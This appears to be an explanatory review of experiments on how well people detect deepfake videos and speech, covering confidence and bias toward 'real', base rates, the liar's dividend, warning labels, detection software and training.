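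Fatima, Wu and Uzun tested 490 Americans on AI-manipulated videos and found 66.3% accuracy, according to OwnYourAI's *Beyond the Naked Eye*, a summary of their paper. Xue and colleagues report that more of those participants were underconfident (27.6%) than overconfident (22.4%).

However, people still tend to judge videos as real. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026), Prolific workers gave 960 judgments on 96 videos, some with altered sound, pictures or both. They rarely called a real video fake but missed many of the altered ones.

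### Why the results differ

The table compares the main video experiments. The shares of "real" answers for Sarfraz and colleagues and for Chen and Goh were calculated from participants' accuracy on real and fake clips.

| Study | Videos | Accuracy | "Real" answers | Confidence question | Average answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Köbis and colleagues | Face swaps, unknown actors | 57.6% | 67% | Each clip, 50–100; total, after test | 78%; 62% |
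| Somoray and Miller | Face swaps, unknown actors | 60.7% | 51% | Each clip, 50–100; total, after test | 74%; 51% |
| Hashmi and colleagues | Altered faces and voices, celebrities | 65.6% | 59% | Once, after test | 78% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Generated or extended by AI | 60% | 54% | None | None |
| Xue and colleagues | Wholly AI-generated | 62.5% | 51% | Each clip, 0–100; total, before test | 64%; 62% |
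| Chen and Goh | Altered footage, public figures | 76% | 53% | Each clip, 1–5 | 3.6 |

The confidence scale probably explains much of the disagreement about overconfidence. People seem to choose a point near or somewhat above the middle of whatever scale they see. The average answer was 56% of the way up the scale in 2021, 48% in Somoray and Miller's experiment, and 64% in both Xue and colleagues' and Chen and Goh's. If Xue and colleagues' participants had marked the same position on a slider from 50 to 100, their average would have been 82%, and the study would have found overconfidence of nearly 20 points. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared the two scales on the same clips. If it is right, neither the large gap in 2021 nor its absence in 2025 is good evidence of what viewers really believe.

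Estimated scores don't have this problem, and participants didn't consistently overestimate how well they did. They overestimated by about four percentage points in 2021, underestimated by about ten in 2022 and were almost exactly right in 2025. The timing of the estimate may matter, because people who predict their score before the test don't yet know how hard it is.

How participants were recruited explains less of the difference in bias. Paid participants leaned clearly toward answering "real" in the 2021 study and in Hashmi and colleagues' experiment, but not in Xue and colleagues', so payment can't explain why some groups were biased and others weren't. Volunteers for a deepfake study may still be unusually suspicious.

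The type of video may matter more for bias. The strongest leanings toward "real" appeared with altered footage, where most of what the viewer sees is genuine. The two tests of AI-generated clips found a slight leaning at most. Somoray and Miller's face swaps don't fit this pattern, so the type of video can't be the whole explanation.

There is also no clear trend over the years. Accuracy has stayed near 60% in most of these tests, although video generators have changed greatly. Researchers choose clips that are neither obvious nor impossible to judge, so the steady accuracy doesn't show that viewers have kept pace with the generators. Xue and colleagues, for example, tried out 58 videos on 100 people and used the results to select clips of suitable difficulty. Clip length also matters, according to work by Davodi and colleagues that Xue and colleagues cite.

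Growing familiarity with AI video could still make people more suspicious. In *seeing is not believing* (2026), an experiment with 100 people, those who first watched clips labelled as AI-generated were more doubtful of the human-made clips that followed, and less confident in their judgments, than those who had watched only human-made video. Months of AI video in people's feeds might have the same effect as those few minutes of viewing. But Somoray and Miller's volunteers showed no bias in 2022, before such video was common, and the Prolific workers in 2026 still missed many fakes while rarely doubting real clips.

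## What the findings mean for disinformation, and what helps viewers

Köbis and colleagues argue that deepfakes can easily influence people who are bad at detecting them, tend to assume videos are real, and overestimate their own skill. To be influenced, a viewer has to miss the fake, believe what it shows, and then change an opinion or act because of it. The 2021 experiment measured only the first of these steps. The researchers also told viewers in advance that half the clips were fake, a warning people don't get when scrolling through a feed.

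### Viewers who don't expect a fake

In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues told 2,016 Americans that they would be judging people's communication styles. Each participant watched two ten-second Challenge clips and rated features such as the speaker's tone and gaze. The researchers explained what deepfakes are only afterwards, then asked whether the person in each clip was real. Participants were right 51% of the time. They accepted about 72% of the fake clips (1,429) as real, and the published totals imply that they accepted about 73% of the real clips, so whether a clip was fake made almost no difference to their answers.

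Lovato and colleagues compare this with the 66% that Groh and others reported in 2022 for people who were looking for deepfakes in Challenge videos. Surprise may not explain the whole 15-point gap. The unsuspecting participants had to judge from memory and choose between "real" and "fictionally created for this video". A face-swap video shows a real actor in a real room, so someone who noticed a strange face could still have answered "real".

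In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues showed 1,093 people in Britain five videos of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only genuine videos. Another group's fourth video was a deepfake made by a visual effects artist. When asked, 32.9% of those who saw the deepfake said they had noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos. In both groups, the video people most often picked out as odd was genuine.

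A third group learned beforehand that at least one of the five videos was a deepfake. In this group, 21.6% picked only the deepfake, while 45% picked more than one video. The test was strict, because someone who judges each video correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only about 12% of the time. Among participants who chose a single video, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the rate expected from guessing, so they had some ability to find it once they knew to look. Participants who were more confident in their ability to detect deepfakes were no more likely to be right.

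### Familiar speakers

Viewers of the Challenge clips have little to go on except visual flaws. Appel and Prietzel, in *The detection of political deepfakes* (2022), list two other sources of information. One is context, such as a news report explaining that a video is fake. The other is content, as when politicians appear to say something they would never say.

In *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tested how much the words, voice and image each help people detect fakes. They gave 501 people 32 speeches attributed to Joe Biden and Donald Trump, half of them fabricated, in different formats. Participants judged 57% of transcripts correctly, 64% of silent videos, 81% of audio clips and 86% of videos with sound. The words alone helped little, and most of the improvement came from hearing the voice.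 Better voice technology reduces that advantage. In a second experiment, participants recognised 83% of the fakes voiced by actors but 72% of those with a computer-generated voice.

Knowing the speaker can also mislead viewers. The genuine video that participants most often mistook for a fake caught Barack Obama on an open microphone talking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev. The fake they most often took for genuine showed Trump expressing great respect for women. In both cases, viewers may have relied on what they expected a president to say in public.

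People are also more likely to notice a fake without prompting when they know the speaker. Groh and colleagues asked another 200 people only what came to mind after each item. They voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. Appel and Prietzel showed 199 Germans a deepfake in which Boris Johnson endorses Jeremy Corbyn, then his rival for prime minister, and 41% said or suspected that it was fake. More of them cited the content than technical flaws. But the researchers showed no genuine video of Johnson, so we don't know how many viewers would have doubted a real one.

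These results are much better than those for the Cruise deepfake, which was skilfully made and had neutral content. Unsuspecting viewers can catch a clumsy fake of a president saying something outrageous, but may well miss a polished one that says nothing surprising.

### When fakes are rare

Suppose a feed has 10,000 videos, 100 of them fake, and viewers judge them as accurately as they did in 2021, when they correctly identified 40.2% of fakes and mistook 24.9% of real videos for fakes.

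| | Called fake | Called real | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fakes | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Real videos | 2,465 | 7,435 | 9,900 |

Viewers would flag 2,505 videos, and only 1.6% of those flags would be right. Lewis and colleagues give the general formula. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alarm rate and p the base rate, then

share of flags that are right = Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

The result is so low because a "fake" verdict from such a viewer multiplies the odds that a video is fake by only about 1.6 (H/F). In this feed, that raises the probability from 1% to 1.6%.

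In a feed with few fakes, like the one in the example, viewers' bias toward answering "real" prevents far more errors than it causes. An unbiased viewer with the same sensitivity would catch about 59 of the 100 fakes instead of 40, but would reject about 1,600 more real videos. In the laboratory, where half the clips were fake, the bias slightly reduced viewers' accuracy.

This calculation assumes that error rates stay the same when fakes become rarer. Groh and colleagues tested part of that assumption by showing 1,006 people sets of speeches that were either 20% or 80% fake, without telling them the share. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But people who saw mostly fakes were 7.2 points more accurate on real speeches and 5.8 points less accurate on fakes, so they were less inclined to answer "fake". Perhaps they were trying to balance their answers. If so, people looking for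 fakes in a mostly genuine feed would raise even more false alarms than the example suggests.

Most people aren't looking for fakes, and they probably flag far fewer videos. At the unprompted rates of 32.4% for fakes and 6% for real videos, viewers would suspect 32 fakes and 594 real videos, so about 5% of their suspicions would be right.

The base rate of fakes is uncertain and may now be far above one in a million, the upper limit Facebook's researchers suggested in 2020. According to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), the digital forensics expert Hany Farid estimates that half of widely viewed online content is fake. His estimate covers content in general, not just video. If half of videos were fake, viewers with the 2021 error rates would be right about 62% of the time when they flagged a video as fake.

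Poor detection also strengthens the liar's dividend, the benefit liars get from dismissing genuine recordings as fake, because most viewers cannot refute the lie by watching the recording. Suppose a politician calls a genuine recording a deepfake, and a voter thinks there is a 50% chance that the claim is true. If the voter then watches the recording and finds it convincing, their belief that it is genuine should rise only to about 56%, given the 2021 error rates.

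### From belief to effect

A deepfake that people believe may still influence them no more than a written lie. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies of how deepfakes affect beliefs, memories and behaviour. Some found that deepfakes lowered opinions of politicians or created false memories. But only six compared deepfakes with other forms of misinformation, and their results conflicted. Two found deepfakes more credible and vivid than text, while others found them no more credible and no better at creating false memories. None of the 22 studies measured effects after a delay or observed real behaviour such as voting.

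In a similar comparison, Appel and Prietzel gave 445 Germans a false news article about a leaked video of Johnson and showed half of them the deepfake as well. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the video rated the article's accuracy at 3.13, compared with 2.98 for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The video did not significantly change their opinion of Johnson's leadership either. Many viewers in the earlier study had recognised this deepfake, so a more convincing one might have had more effect.

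A deepfake can also influence people who don't believe it. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants saw either a genuine political address or a deepfake of a politician making extreme statements. They found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but the deepfakes still lowered their opinion of the politicians, most of all among supporters. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

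Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, studied what happens when people know that a video is fake. They made videos of an invented official admitting to taking a bribe and an invented vegan influencer admitting to eating meat. Each video had a real version with an actor and a deepfake version. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that the video was a deepfake. The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

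| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bribe, deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Bribe, real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Eating meat, deepfake | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Eating meat, real | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

When slot-machine noise drowned out the official's confession, only 10.4% judged the official guilty based on the video. The specific warning therefore removed roughly half of the deepfake's influence. Disbelief in the warning doesn't explain the rest, because in an earlier experiment with the bribe video, 28 of the 52 people who accepted that it was fake still used it to conclude that the official was guilty.

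The invented setting may exaggerate this effect. Viewers who are asked whether a character is guilty may treat the confession as part of the story, just as filmgoers consider a murderer in a film guilty even though the story is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The same experiments offer some evidence for the liar's dividend, in which a false claim of fakery can weaken genuine evidence. Falsely labelling the real bribe video a deepfake cut the share of participants who relied on it from 89.7% to 65.8%. The drop was small for the real influencer video, and the fall in guilt ratings was not statistically significant.

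### Recorded cases

In March 2022, weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender appeared online. It had little chance of success. Clark and Lewandowsky note that its quality was poor and that Zelensky publicly dismissed it. Appel and Prietzel add that government agencies had warned Ukrainians to expect such a video, though nobody knows how much the warning helped. Ukrainians could judge the video by its context and content as well as its visible flaws, so their reaction is weak evidence of whether they could have spotted a good face swap of a stranger.

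False videos can spread widely without AI. Appel and Prietzel describe a 2019 video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that used ordinary editing to make her seem drunk. It drew more than 2.5 million views on Facebook within days.

Some of the clearest cases involve people calling genuine recordings fake. In January 2021, supporters of Donald Trump suggested that a real video of him conceding the election was a deepfake. Ching and colleagues cite a study of Twitter posts about the war in Ukraine, which found that the most common misinformation about deepfakes was the claim that real material was fake. The 2021 experiment, which used neutral clips, did not find this excessive suspicion.

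In February 2026, a missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. CBS News reports that President Trump initially suggested someone other than the United States might have fired it, and that Iran released video as evidence that the missile was American. Viewers had political reasons to accept or reject that video, and the laboratory results suggest that most of them could not have told whether it was genuine by looking closely.

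### Help from software and other people

In 2021, neither warning people about the dangers of deepfakes nor paying them for correct answers made a measurable difference, and written tips did little in later tests. An AI prediction seems to help more. In the 2022 experiment by Groh and others, visitors to a website judged a video, saw a leading detection program's estimate of how likely it was to be fake, and could then change their answer. Lovato and colleagues report accuracy of 66% for people alone, 65% for the program alone and 73% for people with its help. The gain is approximate because the 66% and the 73% come from different groups of visitors. Bray and colleagues also point out that a version of the experiment with 304 paid participants had no group that worked without the program.

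Visitors who copied the program every time would have scored 65%, so the benefit depends on people recognising some of its mistakes. A wrong prediction can also persuade someone to abandon a correct answer. In *Is this real?* (2026), a detection program was far better than people at classifying pictures of faces, but people were better at classifying videos, which the program tended to label fake. Where fakes are rare, that tendency causes many real videos to be labelled fake.

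Programs can also fail on material unlike their training data. *Warning* (2023), a study of AI-generated speech, measured how often listeners and programs rated a random fake clip as more suspicious than a random real one. Guessing would score 50%. Programs scored 100% on familiar kinds of speech but 25% on unfamiliar kinds, because they often classified genuine speech as fake. Individual listeners scored 74%.

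Averaging the answers of many listeners raised the score to about 95%, because people made different mistakes that partly cancelled out. This works only if enough people can hear or see a difference. For most of the scenes in the 2021 experiment, nearly as many viewers called the real version fake as called the fake version fake, so averaging more answers would help little.

### Training

Hearing examples of fake speech beforehand raised individual listeners' scores by less than two points. Training with feedback could do more, because people learn which of their clues work. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, where participants learned the answer after each speech, accuracy rose by 0.12 percentage points per item, or nearly four points over the whole test. Accuracy did not improve in two of their experiments without feedback, but it did in a third, where participants distinguished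 the presidents' voices from actors' voices. People may therefore be able to learn without feedback too.

Claims of larger gains need checking against the mix of real and fake videos in the test. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 points. It used 25 deepfakes and only four real videos, so someone who called everything fake would have scored 86%. Training that only made people more suspicious would also have raised accuracy sharply. Pal (2026) reported in *What happens when AI detectors fail?* that researchers think structured training can dramatically improve people's ability to identify AI-generated faces. For video, a convincing test would need to show that trained viewers catch more fakes without rejecting more real clips, and that they can still do so weeks later with fakes from a new generator.

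Training may also help in ways that detection scores don't measure. Kang and Valadez (2025), in *Deepfakes' Cognitive, Emotional, and Behavioral Impact*, combined 24 experiments involving 20,685 participants and concluded that media literacy can reduce the harmful effects of deepfakes, depending on the topic and the type of training. But in the experiment that Petrova describes, a media literacy message had almost no effect.

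### Labels

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. A label means viewers don't have to detect fakes themselves, which they do poorly, but the bribe and influencer experiments suggest that it removes only part of a fake's influence. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, confirmed this in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake witness accuse a politician. A warning that the video was a deepfake and probably false made people less sure of the politician's guilt, but they still suspected the politician more than people who hadn't seen the video. The video gave participants their only named suspect, and the researchers suggest that people keep believing a discredited accusation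 when they have no other explanation. If so, a label would work better alongside an account of what really happened.

In the bribe experiment, a general warning did not make people more likely to think the video was a deepfake, but it made them rely less on the confession, even when the video was real. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore advise against general warnings. Labels on individual videos are more precise, but Spearing and colleagues note that such labels may lead people to assume that anything without one is true.

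Both teams tested only labels that called a video fake. A provenance label records where a video came from and any edits to it. It could help most with disputed genuine recordings, because it gives viewers evidence they can't get by watching the video. But many genuine recordings would have no such label, especially those bystanders film on their phones, and viewers who came to expect labels might trust unlabeled ones less.
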